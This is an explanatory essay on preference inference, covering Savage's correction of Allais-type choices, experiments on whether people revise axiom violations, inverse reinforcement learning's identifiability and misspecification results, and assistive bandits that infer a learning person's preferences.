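At first Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Then he noticed that tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice. Without them, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the guaranteed $500,000, so he kept his preference for gamble 1, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

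Bleichrodt and colleagues' method could correct the other choice instead. Their model replaces each probability with a decision weight. Suppose someone with Savage's original preferences gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19, an 11% chance 0.20, a 99% chance 0.91 and a 10 in 11 chance 0.72. Suppose also that the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. The values of the gambles are then:

gamble 1 = 1

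gamble 2 = 1.2 × 0.19 + 1 × (0.91 − 0.19) ≈ 0.95

gamble 3 = 1 × 0.20 = 0.20

gamble 4 = 1.2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.23

This person makes Savage's original choices. If they followed his reasoning, they would also prefer the certain $500,000 to the 10 in 11 chance, by 1 to about 0.86, and so choose gambles 1 and 3. But if we replace the weights with the true probabilities, gamble 2 is worth 1.2 × 0.10 + 0.89 = 1.01 and beats gamble 1, and gamble 4 beats gamble 3 by 0.12 to 0.11. Both corrections satisfy expected utility theory but lead to opposite choices. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that Savage's reasoning leads to the one correct answer.

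### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would correct themselves as Savage did. They call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would correct it after understanding the axiom and their own choices. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students.

First, participants saw six axioms presented as rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if someone chose A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would give them A over C. The experiment also included "control" rules that did the opposite, such as giving them C over A. Next, participants made 33 lottery choices, many of which tended to produce violations of the axioms. Finally, they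 saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Decisions at every stage could determine their pay.

On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom, compared with about 10% for the controls. But people who selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't select it, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows how participants dealt with conflicts between their choices and the axioms they had selected. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people made other combinations of changes.

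| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed the choices to fit the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the controls. This suggests that many saw their original choices as mistakes. The conflicts they left unresolved are harder to interpret, because some people may have become tired of revising.

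The evidence for independence is weaker. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite just as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention, but some revisions may also show only a willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data for each axiom separately. They found robust evidence that people favoured the axiom over its control when revising for only two of the six: transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who picks p from p, q and r to also pick p from p and q. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the latter result, with smaller effects. The researchers suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complex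 axioms even after an explanation.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the implausible controls had made the axioms look more attractive. They removed the controls and let people reconsider all their choices, including those that fitted the axioms. They also used lotteries that might give people a reason to break an axiom. In one pair, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but the first gave a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%, so the first was better by the usual standard. However, there was a 20% chance that the first would pay nothing when the second paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid regretting that outcome might deliberately choose the second.

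Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person kept it and didn't endorse the axiom at the end. Nearly 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. The researchers changed several parts of the design at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. But the difference between the two experiments suggests that what people conclude about their choices may depend on how the experimenter asks them to reflect.

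### Do revisions uncover a ranking or create one?

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, then decides that she wants her choices to be transitive. She can reverse any one of them:

- reversing the first gives the ranking B, C, A
- reversing the second gives C, A, B
- reversing the third gives A, B, C

Transitivity requires her to change a choice but doesn't determine which one. If she already had a ranking, she can look for the choice that didn't fit it; otherwise, she creates one by deciding which choice to reverse. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched all of those choices to fit the rule. This person may have used the rule to fill gaps in their preferences, or they may have had slight preferences all along, since the logistic choice model predicts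 the most errors when two options have nearly the same utility.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations better by randomly varying which of the three choices people reconsider first. If they are correcting a slip, they should reverse the same choice regardless of the order. If they are creating a ranking, the order could affect the final ranking. Asking for each choice several times before pointing out the conflict would also help. Someone who picked C over A only once in five attempts probably slipped, whereas someone who picked it every time either had a persistent bias or changed their preference when they revised the choice. Checking the revised ranking a month later would be less useful, because people can stick to a ranking they have just made up.

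The result of reflection can depend on where it starts, even when the reasoner makes no errors. Suppose SuperReasoner prefers a large slice of cake to a small one but has no preference between fruit and either slice. He decides to fill these gaps as he comes to them and to keep his preferences transitive. If his first choice is between fruit and the small slice, with the slice at the front, he takes the slice and must then rank both slices above fruit. If his first choice is between fruit and the large slice, with the fruit at the front, he takes the fruit and must then rank it above both slices. He ends up with opposite rankings of fruit and cake, although he has the same information and reasons perfectly in both cases.

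Someone who defends informed preferences could keep only the comparisons that come out the same wherever reflection starts. SuperReasoner would then prefer the large slice to the small one, but fruit would remain unranked against both. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's criterion to the results of reflection instead of ordinary choices, and can leave the same kind of gaps. An experimenter could estimate how common such gaps are by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts in different orders and comparing their rankings once further thought no longer changes them.

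## Inverse reinforcement learning and what behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose a fixed reward function guides everything someone does. An observer who watched her forever might still be unable to work out what the function is. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it from her behaviour, and researchers have proved fairly precise results about how far this can succeed.

### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

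A retired teacher has a flat in town and a cottage at the coast. At the start of each week she decides where to spend it, and so far she has always chosen the coast. An observer wants to know how much a week in each place is worth to her. He knows where each choice takes her and that her discount factor γ is 0.9, which means a reward next week counts 0.9 times as much to her as the same reward now.

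Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first formal account of the problem in 2000. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they worked out which reward functions remain possible if the observed policy is optimal. Let V(s) be the discounted total reward that the teacher gets by starting in state s and following her policy. The policy is optimal if, for every state s and every action a,

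V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × [expected V of the next state]

The right-hand side is what she would get by taking action a once and then returning to her usual policy. If no single departure from that policy would leave her better off in any state, no series of departures would either, so checking one action at a time is enough.

Say a week at the coast is worth y and a week in town is worth x. Always choosing the coast gives her y + 0.9y + 0.81y + …, which adds up to 10y. Spending one week in town first gives x + 0.9 × 10y, or x + 9y. Her policy is optimal if 10y ≥ x + 9y, which means y ≥ x. So her behaviour shows that she likes the coast at least as much as the town, but not how large the difference is.

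A reward of zero everywhere also passes the test, because V is then 0 in every state and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. This reward fits any behaviour in any environment, just as a constant utility function fits every shopping record. The observer therefore needs another rule to choose among the reward functions that pass. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recount that the earliest algorithms chose the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives the coast 1 and the town −1, although nothing the teacher has done shows that she dislikes the town.

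Assuming optimality also makes the method very sensitive to exceptions. If she spends 99 weeks at the coast and one in town, she has taken both actions in the same situation. Both can be optimal only if town and coast are worth exactly the same to her, so the method would have to infer that she has no preference for the coast.

### Allowing for noise

Later methods use the logistic choice rule instead. In Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's 2007 version, the utility of taking action a in state s is Q(s, a), the total reward from taking a now and acting optimally from then on. If a week at the coast is worth 1 more than a week in town, Q is also 1 higher for the coast, and with β = 1 she goes there 73% of the time.

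Their method is Bayesian. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choices under that function. Suppose the observer thinks the coast is equally likely to be worth 1 more than the town, 1 less, or the same. He then sees her choose the coast in eight weeks out of ten. The probability that she prefers the coast rises to 86%, while the probability that she is indifferent falls to 14% and the probability that she prefers the town falls to 0.2%. Because the method gives each reward function a probability, the observer can see how much remains uncertain.

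Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a maximum-entropy version in 2008, in which the person maximises her total reward plus a bonus proportional to the entropy of her choices. Entropy measures unpredictability, and is 0 when the choice is certain and about 0.69 for an even chance between two options. The best policy again follows the logistic rule, but she now allows for the noise in her later choices when she values today's options. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, she values them as if she will act perfectly from next week on.

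To fit the maximum-entropy model, the algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function, computes the policy that follows from it, and compares that policy with the person's recorded choices. It raises the reward for whatever the person does more often than predicted, lowers it for whatever she does less often, and repeats until the predicted and observed frequencies match.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists independently reached almost the same formula. In the economists' models, the person never makes a mistake. Each week a private shock, such as a headache or an invitation, adds to or subtracts from the reward for each option. She sees the shocks and chooses the best option, but the observer can't see them, so her choices look random to him. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution and are independent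 from week to week, her choice probabilities are logistic.

The same formula therefore describes a person who makes mistakes, a person who enjoys variety, and a person who always has a good reason that we can't see. We can't tell from the data which of these she is. On the economists' reading, her preferences change every week, but no change carries over to the next week. Rawat and Rust call the independence of the shocks restrictive and say economists assume it mainly to keep the computation manageable.

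### Reward functions that no amount of data can separate

Suppose the observer has watched the teacher long enough to know her choice probabilities exactly. She chooses the coast 73% of the time, whether she starts the week in town or at the coast. He also knows that β = 1. The table shows two reward functions that fit these probabilities.

| Where she starts | Where she spends the week | Seaside function | Homecoming function |
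|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Town | 0 | 0 |
| Town | Coast | 1 | −8 |
| Coast | Coast | 1 | 2 |
| Coast | Town | 0 | 10 |

Under the seaside function, she likes being at the coast. Under the homecoming function, she hates the journey out, mildly enjoys the coast, and loves coming back to town. The two functions describe different motives but lead to the same behaviour. If she starts in town, moving to the coast for good is worth 10 under the seaside function and −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10 under the homecoming function. If she starts at the coast, staying for good is worth 10 under the seaside function and 20 under the homecoming function. Returning to town for good is worth 0 under the seaside function and 10 under the homecoming function. Every plan that starts at the coast is worth 10 more under the homecoming function, so she has no reason to choose differently.

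The general recipe is called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

She loses on leaving a state whatever she gained on entering it, so over a whole lifetime the changes cancel, except for −Φ of the state where she started, which she can't choose. In the example, Φ is 0 for the town and −10 for the coast.

More data wouldn't help. The teacher's behaviour consists of two numbers, her probability of choosing the coast from each starting place, but the reward function consists of four. However precisely the observer measures the two probabilities, they leave two of the four reward numbers free, one for each Φ.

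Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all possible policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first is potential shaping, the second is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and the third is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if the train to the coast is late half the time, a reward of 1 for every journey is equivalent to 2 for a punctual journey and 0 for a late one. If people choose by one of the logistic models and the observer uses the right one, the reward function he infers can differ from the true one only in these ways. He can then safely use it to advise the teacher, provided that her surroundings stay the same.

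Assuming optimal behaviour leaves far more undetermined. A function can make the right policy best and still rank all the others in the wrong order, which would matter if the cottage flooded and she had to settle for her second choice.

Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit a person's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. Under this reward function, no state is worth more than any other, so she has no reason to think ahead. It would imply that someone who goes to the dentist to avoid toothache enjoys going. The function only summarises the person's choices, but it scores as well as her true reward function on the usual test of fit.

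Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Assuming that a week in town is worth 0 wherever the teacher starts, for example, rules out the homecoming function. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, but its rewards and its predictions about new circumstances may be wrong.

### Watching the same person in different environments

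Observing the teacher in new circumstances can distinguish functions that imply the same behaviour in the old ones. Suppose she sells the cottage and rents one by the week, and a coach brings her back to town every Sunday. Each week now starts in town whatever she does, so she only has to compare the rewards for the coming week. Under the seaside function, she still chooses the coast 73% of the time. Under the homecoming function, a week at the coast lowers her reward by 8, and she never gets the reward for coming home because the coach ride isn't one of her choices. She would therefore go about once in 3,000 weeks.

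Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. As Rawat and Rust report it, observing someone in two environments is enough to determine their reward function up to an added constant, if the same actions lead to sufficiently different results in each. Painting the cottage would not help, because it would reveal nothing about how she feels about the journey.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the environments. It first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. Then it repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would be most informative about the parts of the function that are still uncertain. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at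 a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. Some error remains if the function is later used in an environment that depends on something none of the earlier ones tested.

One experiment used sets of 100 mazes that shared the same goals and rewards. When the algorithm actively chose mazes from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The active version often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same. Actively choosing environments didn't help when they all revealed the same information.

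The demonstrators in these experiments were simulations that followed the maximum-entropy model exactly, and the algorithm was given their noise level. So the results show how much a good choice of environment can help once the choice model is right, but an observer would still need a way to find the right choice model for a person.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn from a person's behaviour without knowing how she turns her wants into choices. They call the rule that does this a planner. It takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all of her skill, habits and biases. If her planner is p and her reward function is R, her policy is p(R). The observer sees the policy and has to split it into p and R.

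Go back to the teacher who always chooses the coast. All of these pairs predict what she does:

- She prefers the coast and plans well.
- She prefers the town and always picks the option that is worst for her.
- She cares about nothing and goes to the coast out of pure routine.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and looks no further than the present week.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. They also show that if a planner p and a reward function R fit the policy, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then proceeds like p, because the two reversals cancel.

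More observation can't show which explanation is correct, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation. Asking the teacher what she wants wouldn't be enough either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that reliably gets things backwards would get the answer backwards too.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument goes as follows:

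1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the "pure routine" pair with a few extra lines of code, and the same goes for the pair that rewards her for whatever she does.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
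4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines. So a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code, as they do in ordinary languages.

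They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this without proving it. A sensible pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how serious each mistake is. For the social security experiment, it would have to specify how much of each price was due to the anchor, and why the effect seemed larger for some goods than for others. The choices alone don't determine any of this, and people disagree about it. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what was rational in Allais's problem, their subjects gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

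Knowledge of human psychology could supply the missing constraint. We judge what other people want all the time and often agree. Nobody seriously thinks that the teacher hates the coast and goes there by mistake every week. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people must share beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wants are likely, and that these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, don't come from observing behaviour alone. Researchers can build such assumptions into an algorithm. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that people may be short-sighted in specific ways that psychologists have described, and inferred the degree of short-sightedness together with the preferences.

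Another idea is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. That would give the observer a theory of the planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that it wrongly assumes people's main goal is roughly to maximise reproductive success.

The reply works against wholesale reversals. It helps much less with the disputed cases, where psychologists can describe how people choose but can't say which choices are errors, as Infante and colleagues argued about the price of a mug. One of the degenerate pairs, a reward of zero combined with a routine, is also close to the truth for someone who has no preference between coast and town and goes on doing what she did last time, though it seems absurd as a description of someone who loves the coast. The observer can't dismiss this pair as a mathematical trick unless he already knows that she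 has a preference.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

In practice, observers pick a choice model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors are harmless. If the observer uses Ramachandran and Amir's model and only needs to find the best policy, the real pattern of noise can be quite different, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and the actions she takes most often in each state are the best ones. If the observer needs to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong value for β. In the maximum-entropy model, the only error that preserves the ranking is a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. If the observer assumes that behaviour is optimal, no error is harmless.

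Many people don't meet the condition that the best action is also the most frequent. If someone wants to give up smoking but smokes on most days, an observer using the method would conclude that she prefers to smoke. The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the teacher's cottage had a burst pipe and the observer didn't know, he would count her week in town as evidence against the coast. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes of this kind can be catastrophic.

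Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how large the resulting errors can be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Two unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a distance of almost 1 under logistic models and any other model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward.

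Weak preferences show how this can happen. With β = 1, the teacher goes to the coast 50.1% of the time if it is worth 0.004 more to her than the town, and 49.9% of the time if it is worth 0.004 less. An observer whose estimate is off by a fifth of a percentage point can therefore get her ranking backwards, and sampling error alone could easily cause this even after 10,000 weeks. But the distance doesn't measure how much she loses from the mistake, which is almost nothing for a preference of 0.004.

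Their result about discounting is more worrying. Suppose the teacher's true discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. If her true reward function is the seaside function, she chooses the coast 73% of the time with either discount factor, so nothing in her behaviour reveals the mistake. Potential shaping with Φ = −1,000 for the coast gives another function that fits perfectly if γ is 0.9. It assigns −899 to the journey out, 101 to each further week at the coast and 1,000 to the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to the coast for good is worth

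−899 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 10

which is better than the 0 she gets by staying in town. With her true discount factor, it is worth about −82. An assistant that combined this reward function with the true discount factor would tell her to stay in town.

The effect doesn't depend on the size of the mistake, because a larger Φ can offset a smaller mistake. Skalse and Abate prove that any error about the discount factor or about where actions lead can produce a distance of 0.5 or close to it. Economists' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so observers will usually have the discount factor at least slightly wrong.

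These are worst cases, and an algorithm that favoured small rewards would never choose a function with entries of −899 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible reward functions can remove the problem, but the observer then has to be sure that the limited set still contains the true one. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found less extreme results in 2021, when they tested inverse reinforcement learning on many models of human bias. A wrong model could lead to large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

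The method can also be useful when nobody knows whether the reward function is right. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. To suggest a good route, the function only has to predict which routes drivers will like under ordinary conditions. It could misrepresent why they like them, as the homecoming function does for the teacher, and the recommendations would be equally good until conditions changed.

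### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Another option when a choice model is doubtful is to do without one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use data from several people, none of whom needs to be good at the task. For each person, the observer states an upper limit on how far their results fall short of the best possible. The observer then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their own limit.

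Suppose one of three roads to the airport has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. Three drivers make ten trips each. Two of them take road B seven times and road A three times, and the third takes road C seven times and road A three times. The observer knows that each driver gets at least 30% of the maximum possible reward. If B were the good road, the third driver would get nothing, and if C were, the other two would get nothing, so the good road must be A, even though every driver usually avoids it. A maximum-entropy method that treated the three drivers as equally noisy would pick B, which accounts for 14 of the 30 trips.

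Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of surviving functions, and that sufficiently varied demonstrators can identify the right set even if none of them is close to optimal. They also construct examples in which a maximum-entropy method stays wrong by a fixed amount while their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Their tests in simple grid worlds and on a language model fit the theory.

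Ng and Russell's problem still arises. If the drivers' rewards could take any values, a function that makes all three roads equally good would satisfy every limit, because no driver would ever fall short of the best result. Kim and colleagues add further rules to exclude such functions. The limits are also hard to set, because the observer has to know something about the best result to say how far someone falls short of it. He might know this for drivers, from their arrival times. He has no such measure for the teacher, and if he set her limit too strictly, he could exclude her true reward function without noticing.

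### Where the stability assumption enters

Stigler and Becker's method works here too: the observer can keep the reward function fixed by including the person's entire history in each state. But then no state ever occurs twice. The observer sees one choice in each state and never a frequency, so he has nothing to fit. To learn from repetition, he has to assume that the teacher's situation this week is the same as last week's in every way that affects her preferences. Each step of the method relies on this:

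- Ng and Russell's condition uses the same R for this week's reward and for everything in V. If the teacher preferred the town last year and the coast this year, she has taken both actions in the same state, and the condition implies that she was indifferent all along.
- The Bayesian method multiplies together the probabilities of all her choices under one reward function, so it ignores their order, as the pooled estimate for tea and coffee did.
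- In the economists' version, preferences may vary from week to week, but only through shocks that are independent of one another. A new taste that lasts for a year breaks this condition.
- The results on potential shaping describe what remains unknown after unlimited data. Collecting more data takes longer, and a longer record leaves more time for her preferences to change.
- Comparing environments works only if her reward function survives the move. If a few trips by coach gave her a taste for short visits, the observer would be combining evidence about two different functions.
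- Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs contain one planner as well as one reward function. A person who is still finding out what she likes, or getting better at planning, doesn't fit a single pair.
- Skalse and Abate's theorems compare a true and an assumed way of acting on the same reward function. They set no limit on the error when the function itself moves.
- Kim and colleagues assume one reward function for all the demonstrators, which is stability between people instead of over time. Two drivers who want different things may leave no function that satisfies both limits, or only a compromise that neither of them holds.

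## Inferring the aims of a person who is still learning or changing

A new employee can have lunch at a noodle bar or in the office canteen. Lunch at the noodle bar is excellent on 80% of days (worth 1 to her) and terrible on the rest (worth 0). Lunch in the canteen is always worth 0.5. She tries each place once, then always goes wherever her lunches have been better on average.

If her first noodle lunch is terrible, the noodle bar's average is 0 and she never goes back. After 100 days, an observer who sees only where she eats has counted one lunch at the noodle bar and 99 in the canteen. From these counts, the logistic choice rule with β = 1 gives the canteen a utility about 4.6 higher, although the noodle bar is worth 0.3 more on average. A fifth of new employees would stop going after a terrible first lunch. A few more would have a good first lunch and then enough bad ones to give up.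 In total, a quarter would abandon the noodle bar, assuming they stay with it when the averages are equal.

She doesn't know her own preference, and watching her for longer doesn't reveal it. Under the logistic rule, mistakes are independent, so they average out over many choices, but her mistake lasts because it leads her to avoid the lunches that would correct it.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. In each round, a person picks one option and finds out only what that option pays. They measure her performance by her regret:

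regret after T rounds = T × (average reward of the best option) − (sum of the average rewards of the options she picked)

Each lunch in the canteen adds 0.3 to the employee's total regret, so her average regret per lunch stays close to 0.3. A better learner's total regret might grow only as fast as √T. It would be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. A learner is called "no-regret" if her average regret approaches zero, even if it starts high.

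### An assistant that never sees the rewards

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, add an assistant to the problem. Each round has three steps:

1. The person requests an option, based on the options and rewards she has had so far.
2. The assistant sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person finds out what the assistant picked and gets the reward. The assistant never sees it.

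If the employee already knows what she likes and only makes occasional slips, the assistant can order whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that her total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long this goes on. For two options the limit is

(difference in average reward) / (√f − √g)²

where f is the share of her requests that go to the better option and g the share that go to the worse one. If she requests the noodle bar 90% of the time, the limit is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which is less than the cost of three lunches in the canteen.

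The same assistant can fail when she is still learning. If her first noodle lunch is bad, she requests the canteen, the assistant orders from there, and neither ever sees anything that would change their choice. Chan and colleagues prove that this can keep the average regret above zero forever.

A better assistant explores on her behalf. It could order noodles on days 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, whatever she requests, and on other days order what she has requested most often. Ten of the first 100 days are noodle days, but only 100 of the first 10,000, so the average daily loss from these orders approaches zero. Her average for the noodle bar approaches 0.8, and she starts to request it. This kind of assistant brings average regret down to zero for anyone who requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other option.

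How quickly an assistant can help depends on how much it can learn from the requests. Suppose the canteen is also hit-or-miss, with a good lunch half the time, and the employee follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, requesting the same place after a good lunch and the other place after a bad one. On her own, she would keep eating in the canteen on 29% of days indefinitely. But the assistant can work out from each request whether the last lunch was good, so it knows everything she knows and can apply the best available learning strategy. Together they can do as well as the best lone learner. Someone who averages over all her lunches chooses better by herself, but she is harder to help, because another request for the noodle bar reveals little about whether yesterday's noodles were good.

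Chan and colleagues turn this into a general limit. For example, an assistant can pick the best of 16 options 95% of the time only if the requests it receives carry at least 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 bits of information about which option is best.

They also trained neural networks to assist simulated people, who chose one of four options in each of 50 rounds. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward when it had the right model of the person, and when it assumed that she already knew what she liked and made random mistakes.

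| How the simulated person chooses | Right model | Assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she has tried less, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy for a lone learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

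With the right model, the assistant helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, who had almost nothing to gain. An assistant that ignored learning usually left people worse off than having no assistant. For three of the five kinds of learner, an observer who ignored learning had a worse estimate of the rewards after five choices than before seeing any.

The wrong model of learning can do harm too. The assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift lost 0.60 when it worked with the learner in the first row. But the assistant trained for the first-row learner helped all the others except the near-optimal one, so an approximate model may sometimes be good enough. No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show which of these learners people resemble.

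In another version, the assistant decided each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose, and it could observe her only when she chose. It learned to try all the options first so that she could find out what they were like, then to watch her choose, and finally to pick the option she seemed to like best.

### What an observer can learn by watching

Most observers can't choose a learner's actions for her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a learner's rewards just by watching her. In their model, her reward function is fixed, and each action gives the same reward every time. They leave random rewards as an open problem. The observer guesses the reward function after each round, and they add up his errors over time.

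They start with a learner whose regret after T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T)/T approaches zero. This condition already rules out the employee who gives up on the noodle bar. The observer can simply guess that whatever she did last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and he acts on his guess in every round, then

his total loss ≤ 1 + f(T)

An observer who copies the learner's last choice may lose up to 1 in the first round, when he has nothing to copy. In each later round he loses what she lost in the round before. If her total loss over T rounds is at most f(T) = √T, he loses at most 101 over 10,000 rounds. When the learner moves between different states, he copies what she last did in each one, and his extra loss can be as high as the number of states, because he has to guess blindly once in each. The guarantee is modest, since he never knows more than she does and can't tell when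 she has found the best action.

The observer can't work out how large the rewards are from the learner's choices alone. Suppose she takes the first of two actions in every round. She has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and none if both are 0.5. The observer's best guess is 0.75 and 0.25, which is off by 0.25 on each reward in both cases. Any other guess is off by more on at least one reward in one of the cases. If he guesses once per round for 1,000 rounds, his errors add up to at least 250 in one case or the other, and watching for longer doesn't reduce the average. A good learner may try bad options so rarely that her choices don't reveal how bad they are.

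In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful result for learners who follow a known kind of algorithm. An upper-confidence learner adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far, which shrinks as she tries the option more, and picks the option with the highest total. She soon drops a much worse option but keeps returning to one that is only slightly worse, so an observer can infer how far behind an option is from how often she tries it. Guo and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, he can estimate the rewards as accurately as he likes. They also prove that the less any learner explores, the less accurate the observer's estimates can be.

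The two results are compatible because "no-regret" covers many algorithms, including some that hardly explore, while Guo and colleagues' observer knows which kind the learner uses. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) assumes the observer knows only that the learner uses some randomised no-regret algorithm. It aims to recover her current beliefs about the average rewards instead of the rewards themselves, on the grounds that her actions alone can't reveal anything more about the rewards. For the employee, this would mean correctly inferring that she thinks badly of the noodle bar.

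Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner is noisy. In each round she follows the logistic rule with a fixed β, using her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates converge on the true ones. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and inverts the rule:

estimated reward = (1/β) × [log of the option's share − average of the logs of all the shares]

Only the difference between the estimates matters, so by convention they add up to zero. If β = 1 and she has chosen the noodle bar 73 times and the canteen 27 times, the estimates are about 0.5 and −0.5. Her early ignorance affects the estimates less and less as she makes more choices. If she tosses a coin for her first 100 lunches and then discovers a true difference of 1, the observer will on average estimate a difference of about 0.89 after 1,000 lunches and 0.99 after 10,000.

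Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once she has tried every option, the error in any estimated reward after t choices is at most

(2 / βκ) × √(2 log(2nt/δ) / t) + f(t) / (κt)

with probability 1 − δ. Here n is the number of options, κ is roughly the share of choices that go to the rarest one, and f(t) limits the sum of the learner's own errors up to that point. The first term reflects the luck of the draw in a finite number of choices. The second comes from choices she made before she knew her rewards. If f(t) = √t, both terms shrink towards zero, and four times as many choices roughly halve the error.

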